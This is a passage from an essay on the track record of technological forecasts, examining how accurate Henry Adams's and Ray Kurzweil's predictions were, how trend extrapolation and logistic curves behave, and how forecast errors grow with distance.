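The American historian Henry Adams predicted a sudden break in history long before electronic computers existed. *Running on Empty* (2021) quotes a passage from his autobiography in which he estimated that the power people got from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. He thought a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end of the period as at the start, so his figures imply that the tonnage grew roughly 16 to 21 times.

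Adams believed that society had agreed to measure its progress by coal, and he assumed that coal could also gauge history as a whole. By 1909 he had come to expect the curve of progress to become vertical. Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* gives his date as about 2025, when the gap between pure thought and the material world would close.

Adams's coal figures showed only steady doubling, and a curve that doubles every ten years never becomes vertical. It can do so only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first took ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years. The sudden break came from Adams's theory that history obeys physical laws and that a society can pass directly from one phase to another, as ice becomes water.

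Even the steady doubling didn't last. Twelve more doublings between 1900 and 2020 would have multiplied the world's power about 4,000 times, but actual growth was nowhere near that. Adams had already made a similar mistake about electricity. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, he used to project the growing horsepower of ocean steamers, but assumed growth would reach a limit as coal ran out. After seeing the electric dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, he anticipated "infinite costless energy within a generation".

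Adams turned 55 that year, so he would have been 187 in 2025. Cheap energy may have appealed to him, but a wish to escape death can't explain why he chose a date more than a century after he could expect to die. Readers have often thought he mourned the simpler world of his youth. He extrapolated a trend too far and relied on a weak linking assumption, but there is no sign that wishful thinking led him to do either.

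Hudson Institute judges Adams more favorably, saying that ChatGPT arrived a few years before his predicted date. But the prediction that "the gap between thought and matter will close" is vague enough to fit the telephone or the industrial robot too, so whether it came true depends mostly on who is judging. Adams also based his date on coal and a theory of history, which have little to do with chatbots.

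### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check because he dated so many of them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%. He still cited that figure to Fortune (2017), though he said his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 was wrong.

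Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found about half that score. They split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two years' grace. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. In a second group of volunteers, 57% of verdicts were "false" or "weakly false", but Armstrong and colleagues trusted this result less because they had not randomised or blinded the exercise.

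They still considered 42% impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific, but the gap between this figure and Kurzweil's own worried them. A forecaster who counts his misses as hits can't learn much from them. They advised paying more attention to his model, in which exponential trends in computing continue, than to his personal judgement.

The lowest score comes from one reviewer's check of a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the list in support of the 86% figure. The reviewer counted a prediction as correct only if every part had come true as written. Of the 59 predictions clear enough to rate, just 4 (7%) were correct. Counting a few borderline cases would raise this to 7 of 62. Even some of the correct predictions were easy to get right, such as that the world economy would keep growing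 without a global collapse.

### Computers in clothing and jewellery

Kurzweil's predictions have received scores of 86%, 42% and 7%, partly because the lists of predictions differ somewhat and partly because the scoring rules do. For example, he predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in a wide range of sizes and shapes, and would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery "such as wristwatches, rings, earrings and other body ornaments".

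He marks this as correct. He counts an iPod or a smartphone as a personal computer because it is a computer that serves one person. He also counts a device in a shirt pocket as embedded in clothing, and one of his illustrations is a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. His better examples include running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole. He points out that he only said such computers would be common, not universal.

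A strict reader would reject most of these examples. "Embedded" means built in, and a phone in a pocket isn't built into the clothing. The running shoes qualify, but few people were wearing them in 2009, and hardly anyone had a computer in an earring. The prediction covers both clothing and jewellery, so it fails if either part is wrong.

Someone else might split the sentence into three statements, as Armstrong and colleagues did with some of the longer predictions. Computers did come in many sizes and shapes, but they weren't commonly embedded in clothing or jewellery. Kurzweil therefore scores one out of one by his own rules, none out of one by the strict rules, and one out of three if we split the sentence.

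Any of these methods could be reasonable if everyone agreed on it beforehand. Kurzweil applied his after he knew the outcomes, and he graded himself generously. He predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, and he marked this "essentially correct". The first drone he cites, the Raven-B, has a wingspan of four and a half feet, and the military used it for observation.

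His practice of counting late predictions as essentially correct matters more for the question of bias. By his own account, the 12 "essentially correct" predictions had not fully come true by the end of 2009, but he expected them to within a year or two. He also defended his forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, pointing out that IBM planned to start one in 2012. He argued that his critics had expected such advances to take decades or centuries, so his vision was vindicated even if his predictions were a few years late. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He says that if one passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision will be essentially correct.

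That is a fair reply to someone who said it would never happen, but not to someone who says Kurzweil's dates are too early, since he has just listed 12 that were. It also conflicts with his reason for making forecasts. He told Fortune that "timing is important to everything", and he believes that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Singularity University charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponentially advancing technologies. An executive who launched a product four years too soon because of that course might lose the company, even if the vision was correct.

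### Predictions for 2019

In a follow-up exercise, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the world of 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results, which are clearly worse than those for 2009:

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
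| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The decline in accuracy is consistent with Kurzweil being too optimistic, because a forecaster who overestimates the pace of change will be further off after twenty years than after ten. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that twenty years ahead is harder to predict than ten.

The percentages in the table are of individual verdicts, not predictions. If we average the volunteers' grades for each 2019 prediction and round to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as true and 32 as plainly false. Averaging lowers both counts because a few dissenters are enough to pull an extreme grade towards the middle, so critics who quote the first figure should also quote the second.

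The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all about virtual reality or artificial touch, and they rated all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. He had also expected fully convincing artificial touch, which people would often prefer to physical contact for sex. The two best-rated predictions were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that people would still worry about privacy.

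His most obvious errors were about virtual reality, which wouldn't keep him alive, so fear of death seems unlikely to be the main source of his errors. He may have wanted virtual reality for other reasons.

### Predictions about health and lifespan

A better test would compare all of Kurzweil's predictions about computers with all of his predictions about the body, but nobody seems to have published one. A reader who had graded both sets had the impression, not based on a count, that Kurzweil exaggerated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software.

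By his own scoring, his health predictions for 2009 did quite well, though several were modest. He predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer and heart disease. As evidence, he notes that the American death rate from heart disease fell from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0 in 2006. But he attributes this large fall mainly to new drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure and to better imaging. He calls only some of those drugs early examples of bioengineering, so we can't tell from the death rate how much bioengineering achieved. He also wrote, in a single sentence, that a gene therapy "has cured pulmonary hypertension", a fatal disease, and that the therapy was still in human trials.

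His predictions about lifespan were much bolder. In 1999 he expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019 and to reach 120 by 2029. The first date has passed, and no country's life expectancy is near 100. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year of life expectancy every year. His date for this has moved since then:

| Year of prediction | Predicted date of longevity escape velocity | Years ahead |
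|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2026 | about 2032 | 6 |

Between 2001 and 2016, Kurzweil's predicted date moved back 18 years, so it was further away at the end of that period than at the start. In the ten years since, it has moved back only three more. A critic could attribute the slowdown to Kurzweil's age. At 53 or even 68 he could hope to wait another decade or so, but at 78 he may not live to see the date if it moves back much further. Someone more sympathetic could say that recent progress in AI has given him a real reason for confidence. Both explanations fit, and three dates from one man aren't enough to decide between them.

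In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, but the real gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 years worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. For the annual gain to exceed one year by 2011, as he predicted, it would have had to more than double from his figure, or rise about fivefold from the actual American rate. Life expectancy had been growing at a roughly steady or slowing rate since 1950, so the measurements gave no reason to expect such a jump.

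Anyone could have looked up these figures, and Kurzweil's mistake favored the outcome he wanted. This is the critics' best single example. But he made a similar mistake about computer chips when he claimed that the exponential growth was itself speeding up, at a time when chip engineers widely expected progress to become harder. He may overestimate technological progress in general, whether or not his own survival depends on it.

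*Looking Forward* (1969), by the futurist Jacque Fresco, predicted much longer lives before Kurzweil did. Its foreword introduces a twenty-first-century couple in their forties who can expect to live to 200. Most of the century remains for that prediction to come true. Fresco also thought a crash programme could automate the American economy within about ten years. Everyone would then receive $100,000 a year, worth about $800,000 in 2022, in return for working three hours a week for five years of their lives. He admitted that it probably wouldn't happen so quickly, but more than half a century later nobody has come close. This prediction was about abundance and leisure, so Fresco's hopes may have influenced it without any fear of death.

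### Other futurists

The reviewer who gave Kurzweil 7% scored other well-known futurists by similar rules. The physicist Michio Kaku had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous". About 3% of the predictions in the first half of Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* came true. Patrick Dixon, who advises businesses on future trends, scored 10% for a 1998 book.

Futurists have often been badly wrong about subjects that have little to do with living longer. In 1970 Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about 2010. Dixon noticed that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price but wrong to assume that people would therefore want more lines. Mobile phones and faster internet connections gave them less reason to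 want even one.

People who predict disasters have made the same kinds of mistake. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich presumably wasn't hoping for a famine, so Kurzweil's moving dates don't by themselves show that he couldn't give up hope. More likely, both men had staked their reputations on their forecasts and preferred postponing them to withdrawing them.

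Some long-range forecasters did better. In 2022 Arb Research, a small research firm, scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It graded each prediction as clearly right, clearly wrong, or neither (ambiguous or a near miss), and offered a reward to anyone who found a mistake. All three appear to have been considerably more accurate than Kurzweil or Kaku, even if their near misses are counted as failures.

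But the comparison is unreliable, because Arb found that the writers' predictions were usually very vague and hardly ever named a year and a measurable result. One prediction it graded as clearly right was that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", wording that would not have made the forecaster wrong if this had never happened. Kurzweil loses points under the strict rules partly because he made specific predictions.

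### The errors of the cautious

Doubters have also made bad predictions. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person aeroplane that nobody would ever build a bigger one. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. He ran a competing business, so he had a reason to hope he was right.

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would have great difficulty with ambiguity, a problem most AI researchers of the time had not appreciated. Armstrong and colleagues found that he was often right, and for the right reasons. But he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that people could not use them to make direct progress towards intelligent machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players, and they can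 now write software and converse about almost any subject.

The AI researchers Dreyfus was attacking had made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In 1955 a group of them proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the following summer and expected it to make significant progress on intelligent machines. Armstrong and colleagues call these expectations "wildly inaccurate", but think an impartial observer at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group, because its members knew computers well and Dreyfus was an outsider. The simplest explanation for both sides' errors is that the technology's future was very hard to predict.

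Experts have also underestimated AI recently, as the increasingly early dates in AI Impacts' surveys suggest. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard coding benchmark that year, though a model had already scored 33% on one set of its problems. That set may be easier than the whole benchmark, so the gap could be smaller. The experts' mistake about software doesn't imply that biologists are too cautious about ageing.

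### How much of the error is bias

Kurzweil's known errors are mostly dates that were too early, partly because people who score him count a technology that arrives before his date as a hit. In the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. To measure his bias, we would need the year in which each prediction came true, including those that came true early. But assessors judged his 2019 predictions plainly false in more than half of their verdicts, so it would take a great many early arrivals to balance the late ones. He is very probably too optimistic about how quickly technology changes the world.

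It is much less clear that he is most optimistic about the predictions his life depends on. Escape velocity is already 15 years later than he predicted in 2001, while the supercomputer was due only three years after his date. We would expect this from a man who fears death, but fully convincing virtual reality hasn't arrived either, and self-driving cars missed his date by many years. Medicine is also slow for reasons unrelated to him, since researchers can test a new chip in an afternoon but may have to follow patients for decades to learn whether a drug makes them live longer.

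The strongest evidence of bias is in how Kurzweil grades his own predictions. He scored them 86% accurate, while independent volunteers scored them 42%, and he was as generous about pockets and drones as he was about medicine. Pride in being right would explain this better than a fear of dying. The bias still matters for his forecasts about ageing, because someone who rarely admits errors has little reason to change the method that produced them.

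These scorecards cover only a few people, who were not chosen at random. Kurzweil gets more attention than other forecasters because he is famous for bold predictions. The reviewer who scored the futurists took their names from a Wikipedia list, then added some accurate forecasters from memory for comparison. Choosing from memory favors people with impressive records. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against people who make extreme claims, and with that method he would never predict a transformation until it had almost happened. His perfect record therefore doesn't tell us whether a particular transformation is coming.

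A fairer study would collect every dated prediction from a large group of forecasters, fix the scoring rules in advance, and compare each person's errors on ageing with their errors on subjects they cared less about. It should include forecasters who don't want longer lives. If their dates for medical advances were also fifteen years too early, the fear of death would be a poor explanation for Kurzweil's early dates. Until someone does this, his record is a good reason not to accept 2032 on his word, but we can't know from it how much of his error came from wanting to live.

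## When a technological trend is evidence for a forecast

Kurzweil doesn't ask anyone to accept his dates on his word. He argues from trends, as other transhumanists do.

### The argument from trends

Bostrom (2003) makes the more modest version of the argument in *The Transhumanist FAQ*. He asks readers to compare the world with that of fifty years earlier, and says it is hardly bold to expect at least as much change in the next fifty. Even if progress only continues at the gradual pace it has had since the seventeenth century, he expects dramatic developments within decades. He also cites Derek Price, a historian of science, for the claim that many indicators of science and technology have doubled about every 15 years since at least the late nineteenth century. At that rate they would grow tenfold in fifty years, and nearly ninetyfold between 2003 and 2100. Bostrom concludes that only "an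 abrupt reversal of current trends" would prevent the changes many transhumanists expect this century.

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people imagine the future by assuming today's pace of change will continue, although the pace is rising because better tools help people build the next generation of tools. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then switch to a new one, and in his account the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. He counts five paradigms in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

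He supports this with a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W be people's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and so does computing power. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up the learning, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The final formula in his essay has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

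His data fit this account. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. So he has a long record, a mechanism, and a reason to think the trend will outlast any one technology.

### What exactly is growing

We can't test a forecast unless some observation could show it to be false. Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives a total of 20,460 years, while a smooth doubling gives about 14,800. But nobody in 2100 will be able to tell which figure was closer, because nobody has defined a year of progress.

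Armstrong and Sotala recommend restating vague predictions in a form that observation could contradict, without making them weaker or stronger. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is already in that form. Another writer's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 needs restating, because readers have to study his paper to work out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala add that a restated prediction often rules out less than the original seemed to.

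Bostrom's premise that the fifty years after 2003 will bring as much change as the fifty before may well be true, but we can't tell from it which things will change. Between 1953 and 2003, people landed on the Moon and built the World Wide Web, but they still aged. The following fifty years could bring just as much change without ending ageing.

The trend should also be in something people have measured. Price's indicators are numbers, but they may not measure what matters. A count of scientific papers, for example, could double because scientists had started to split their results across more papers. Speed per dollar is a much better measure, since anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran.

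The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) asked in *Postscript Re* whether Kurzweil's trends could predict anything or whether people were playing "connect-the-dots" with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from about 1901 was better value than the devices of 2001.

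That answer is convincing for computers but much less so for Kurzweil's longer curve, which runs from the first cells through the wheel to the web, because he decides which events count as milestones. Someone else could easily choose different turning points in evolution and get a different curve, whereas two people pricing the same computer should get the same figure.

### From computing power to intelligence

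Even an excellent record of computing power supports a prediction about minds only with an assumption that links the two. Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. He also says that the hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", because intelligence needs the right software too. His main proposal for getting the software is to copy the design of a human brain, using the same tiny scanning robots as for mind uploading. He expected these robots by 2030.

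Kurzweil states his linking assumption, which many forecasters don't. Armstrong and Sotala found a category of predictions they call "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. These forecasters expect AI to arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, often without explaining why nothing else would be needed. But Kurzweil's assumption still needs support, because faster chips are evidence that a computer could run a copied brain, not that anyone will know which details of the brain to copy.

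Kurzweil says that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by only a few years, because exponential growth would soon make up the difference. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a much higher estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. On Kurzweil's curve, that estimate would move the date from about 2024 to between 2034 and 2037. If speed per dollar doubled only every two years, the same correction would delay the date by 25 to 31 years. Whether the error matters therefore depends on the growth rate, and even a ten-year delay matters a great deal to someone who hopes the technology will save his life.

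Armstrong and Sotala judge such links by whether the goal needs only a lot of steady work, which they call grind, or an unexpected insight. Video game companies are often too optimistic about release dates but rarely wildly wrong, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Moore's law may be so regular because it averages the steady work of many engineers.

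A trend can give a date for the whole goal only if steady work is all that remains. Suppose the hardware will be ready in 2030, but AI also needs an insight that has a 5% chance of turning up in any year after that. The median date is then about 2044, and there is a one-in-four chance of waiting until at least 2057. Even if the hardware trend is accurate, most of the uncertainty is about the insight, which the trend doesn't measure. Armstrong and Sotala think that plans to copy a whole brain are among the few with a convincing case that steady work is enough.

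### Exponential and logistic curves

The next problem is the shape of the curve. A quantity x that grows exponentially at the rate r follows this equation:

dx/dt = rx

A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

The part in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling that is still unused. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is therefore lower than that of the exponential only by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. A curve at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of its original rate, and a curve at 10% still grows at 90%.

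We can also work out how close the bend is. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the used part of the ceiling to the unused part doubles in each initial doubling time, which is the time x took to double at the beginning. This ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 1 to 1 at half the ceiling, so it has to grow ninefold, which takes about 3.2 initial doubling times. The table compares the two curves from that point on, in percentages of the ceiling.

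| Initial doubling times later | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 47% |
| 4 | 160% | 64% |
| 6 | 640% | 88% |

With real data, the early slowdown would be very hard to see. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, analysed the price of transistors over 38 years. The natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, equivalent to a price drop of about 39%, and the standard deviation of the yearly change was 0.24. If the number of transistors a dollar buys had been following a logistic curve and had reached 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate would have slipped from 0.50 to 0.45 a year. With that much noise, an analyst would need about ninety years of data at the slower rate to be reasonably sure that growth had slowed, but the number would reach half its ceiling in less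 than five years.

A forecaster can't justify predicting exponential growth by showing that the data fit an exponential curve, because the early part of a logistic curve would fit about equally well. He needs some independent reason to think the ceiling is far off. Relatedly, Bostrom says that analysing physical and engineering constraints is a better strategy than collecting historical parallels, since there are examples of both "impossible" inventions that soon appeared and promised breakthroughs that never did.

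Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect computing power to keep growing exponentially: he calculates that computers won't approach the limits of matter and energy this century, and he expects a new paradigm to arrive whenever an old one reaches its limit. But the second reason makes his law a claim about how often new paradigms arrive. If each paradigm has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, computing power doubles about every two years in the long run when paradigms come 20 years apart, and about every four years when they come 40 years apart.

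His evidence that the next paradigm will arrive on time is that computing has already switched at least four times. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, four successes in four attempts give a 5 in 6 chance of a fifth, and a 5 in 9 chance that the next four switches all succeed. The record is respectable evidence for the next switch, but it doesn't justify calling the pattern a law.

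A forecaster can also choose a curve that rises too steeply. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his twentieth-century data. If we extend it, $1,000 buys the power of one human brain in about 2024 and the power of all human brains in about 2049. If we instead keep the growth rate that his curve had in 2000, the dates are about 2028 and 2068, so the choice of curve moves the first date by only four years and the second by nearly twenty. Farmer and Lafond cite studies by the economist William Nordhaus and others that also found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods. But those studies cover past improvement, and a small error in the curvature becomes very large when the curve is extended another fifty years.

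### Kurzweil, Modis and the internet

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many logistic curves, has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that Modis's own early research on complexity supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis believes that anything growing under competition eventually reaches a limit. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That timing determines whether the singularity comes in 2045, in 2300 or never.

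Modis also made a forecast that we can now check. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) put internet use at 68% of people in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He said the boom years were over and expected no significant growth outside the rich countries for a couple of decades. According to Fisher and Severini, his curve levelled off at about 72%, though he said the figure was notional and that new data could change it. Use in the United States later reached about 92%.

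Modis was right that growth would slow. Pew Research Center (2018) found that American internet use had barely changed since 2016, partly because some groups had hardly any non-users left. PPAI (2018), a trade association, gives Pew's figures as 88% and 89%. But the ceiling was about twenty percentage points higher than Modis thought. At 68%, a curve with a ceiling of 72% has almost finished growing, while one with a ceiling of 92% still has about a quarter of its original growth rate.

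Modis's forecast for poorer countries did worse. According to Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014), 2.5 billion people, or 35% of the world, were online by the end of 2012. Even if every American and European was online, about 24% of everyone else must have been too. That is three times the figure Modis gave seven years earlier. Asymco also found that worldwide use followed a logistic curve, so Modis could have chosen the right kind of curve and still been badly wrong about the ceiling and the timing.

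This was also an unusually easy case, because the share of people using the internet can't exceed 100%. Fisher and Severini accept logistic curves for quantities like this, but doubt that they suit the whole history of technology. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for machine intelligence. A critic who says that Kurzweil's curve must soon bend needs evidence about where that limit is, and Kurzweil needs evidence that it is far away.

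### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond tested how well extending past trends would have predicted the costs of technologies. They collected records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including solar panels, hard drives, chemicals and beer. For each technology, they chose dates in the past, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each date, and compared the resulting forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

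In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost moves each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. A shock doesn't fade away afterwards, so the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ comes from shocks that occur between the forecast and its target date. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend, which grows as the forecaster extends the trend further. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that point the trend error is larger. A longer record reduces the trend error but not the error from future shocks. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, apparently because changes in cost tend to come in runs, and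 Farmer and Lafond adjusted their model to allow for this.

In the worked example, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after their price had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Using 33 yearly changes, the adjusted model gives a median forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. It also gives roughly a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013. That chance would be about 8% if the same trend and noise came from only 16 yearly changes.

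Transformation forecasts usually predict a date rather than a price, so we should express the error in years. One standard deviation in the 2030 solar forecast equals about ten years of progress at the average rate. Someone who predicted in 2013 that solar panels would cost $0.15 in 2030 could easily have been ten years early or late, even without wishful thinking. For transistors, whose prices fell much faster relative to their noise, the same calculation gives an error of about three years. This helps Kurzweil, because people can date progress in computer hardware quite precisely, but he can't assume the same precision for ageing or brain scanning.

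Farmer and Lafond also found that, at long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend predicted. They couldn't rule out chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and had less data beyond that. If the effect is real, people who extend trends will tend to give dates that are slightly too early, even if they don't care about the outcome.

Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at the complete records, so they left out cases such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone partway through one of those histories wouldn't have known whether the technology belonged on the list. We can use their results only to judge how far to trust a cost trend in a technology that really is improving. A forecast about human lifespans would need its own test of this kind.

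### What keeps a trend going

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. Moore's law describes costs falling over time, but the passage of time doesn't cause them to fall. Wright's law says that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. When production grows exponentially, the two laws predict the same steady fall in cost, so we can't easily tell them apart. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from Moore's law, and when one was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

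Wright's law and a simple trend line can fit the same past costs but give different forecasts if production stops growing. Suppose a factory's unit costs fall 20% with each doubling of total output, and total output has been doubling every two years. If yearly output then stops growing, the next doubling will take about three years and the one after that about six. Someone who believes in Wright's law would expect costs to fall more and more slowly, while someone who extends the trend line would expect them to keep falling 20% every two years.

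Armstrong and Sotala suggest finding out what a trend depends on by imagining a small change to history, in anything the forecaster's model ignores, and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. They report that Moore's law survives this test well, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. They also tested a model of Hanson's, which predicts the next technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones. Someone who believes that Protestantism was essential to the industrial revolution, and that its rise was a fluke due to Martin Luther, would have to conclude that the revolution's date was partly a fluke too, and not part of a regular pattern as the model claims. The test can identify this disagreement about history but can't resolve it.

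Kurzweil's curve from the first cells to computers does badly on this test. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed, mammals might have stayed small for another fifty million years, and all the later milestones would have been delayed. To defend the curve as a law, he would have to say that intelligent life would have appeared on schedule anyway. His curve for computers doesn't need that assumption, so it is much better evidence.

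Technological progress stays steady partly because more and more people work on it. According to Fisher and Severini, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years across the economy, with declines in computer chips, farming and cancer research, among other fields. Technology would still improve at the same rate if the number of researchers doubled over the same period. Keeping up an exponential trend can therefore take more effort every year, which a graph of the trend doesn't show.

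If the number of researchers stopped growing and research productivity kept halving every 13 years, all future progress would add up to about 19 years of progress at today's rate. Kurzweil extends a different trend and gets 20,000 years of progress in a single century.

Both figures depend on assumptions that may well be false. If research gets harder because people have already found the easy ideas, its difficulty should rise more slowly once discovery slows, so progress would continue for much longer than the second figure suggests. AI systems might also do the work of millions of extra researchers. That would be close to Kurzweil's model, in which growing resources speed up learning. But he would need evidence that the extra help grows faster than the problems get harder, and a graph of computing power can't show that.

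If technological progress in general were accelerating, we might expect growth in workers' output per hour to speed up. Fisher and Severini report that productivity growth has instead slowed in most industrialised countries over several decades. One explanation, from the economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues, is that slow innovation in some sectors holds back others that depend on them. The slowdown is strong evidence against a general acceleration that has already reached the economy. It is much weaker evidence about what AI will do next, because a technology that can't yet do most jobs can't have had its full effect on output. Some of the economists Fisher and Severini cite expect AI to transform productivity in the coming decades, especially if AGI arrives.

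### What would count against the forecast

A forecaster who predicts something for 2045 can't be proved wrong before then unless he also says what should happen on the way. Kurzweil partly did this by predicting that computing power equal to one human brain would cost $1,000 in about 2023 and one cent in about 2037. But these milestones test only his forecast for computing. Even if computing were exactly on schedule, that wouldn't show whether anyone was closer to copying a mind.

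It would help if forecasters said in advance which results would make them change their dates. For example, one prediction is that people will reach longevity escape velocity in 2032. If medicine now gives back five months of remaining life expectancy per year, as in the earlier illustration, that figure would have to rise to twelve months by 2032. It would reach eight and a half months in 2029 if it rose evenly, or nearly eight if it rose exponentially. If it is still five or six in 2029, the forecaster should move his date back or explain what will cause a sudden jump. If he commits to this beforehand, he can't later claim that he expected five months all along.

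Predictions that little will change need the same scrutiny. Bostrom quotes Wilbur Wright as saying in 1901 that people would not master flight for a thousand years. Wright and his brother flew two years later. He knew more about flying machines than almost anyone, but he apparently had no measured trend and no explanation of why flight would take so long. "It won't happen this century" is also a claim about a date, and anyone who makes it should say what progress by 2040 would change their mind.

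Modis at least gave a figure for his ceiling, which made his forecast falsifiable. Fisher and Severini note that Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and expressed doubt about forecasting any further ahead. That caution follows the principle that uncertainty grows with time, but it also means that his low estimate doesn't support a prediction of stagnation in 2045.

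### Multiplying the steps

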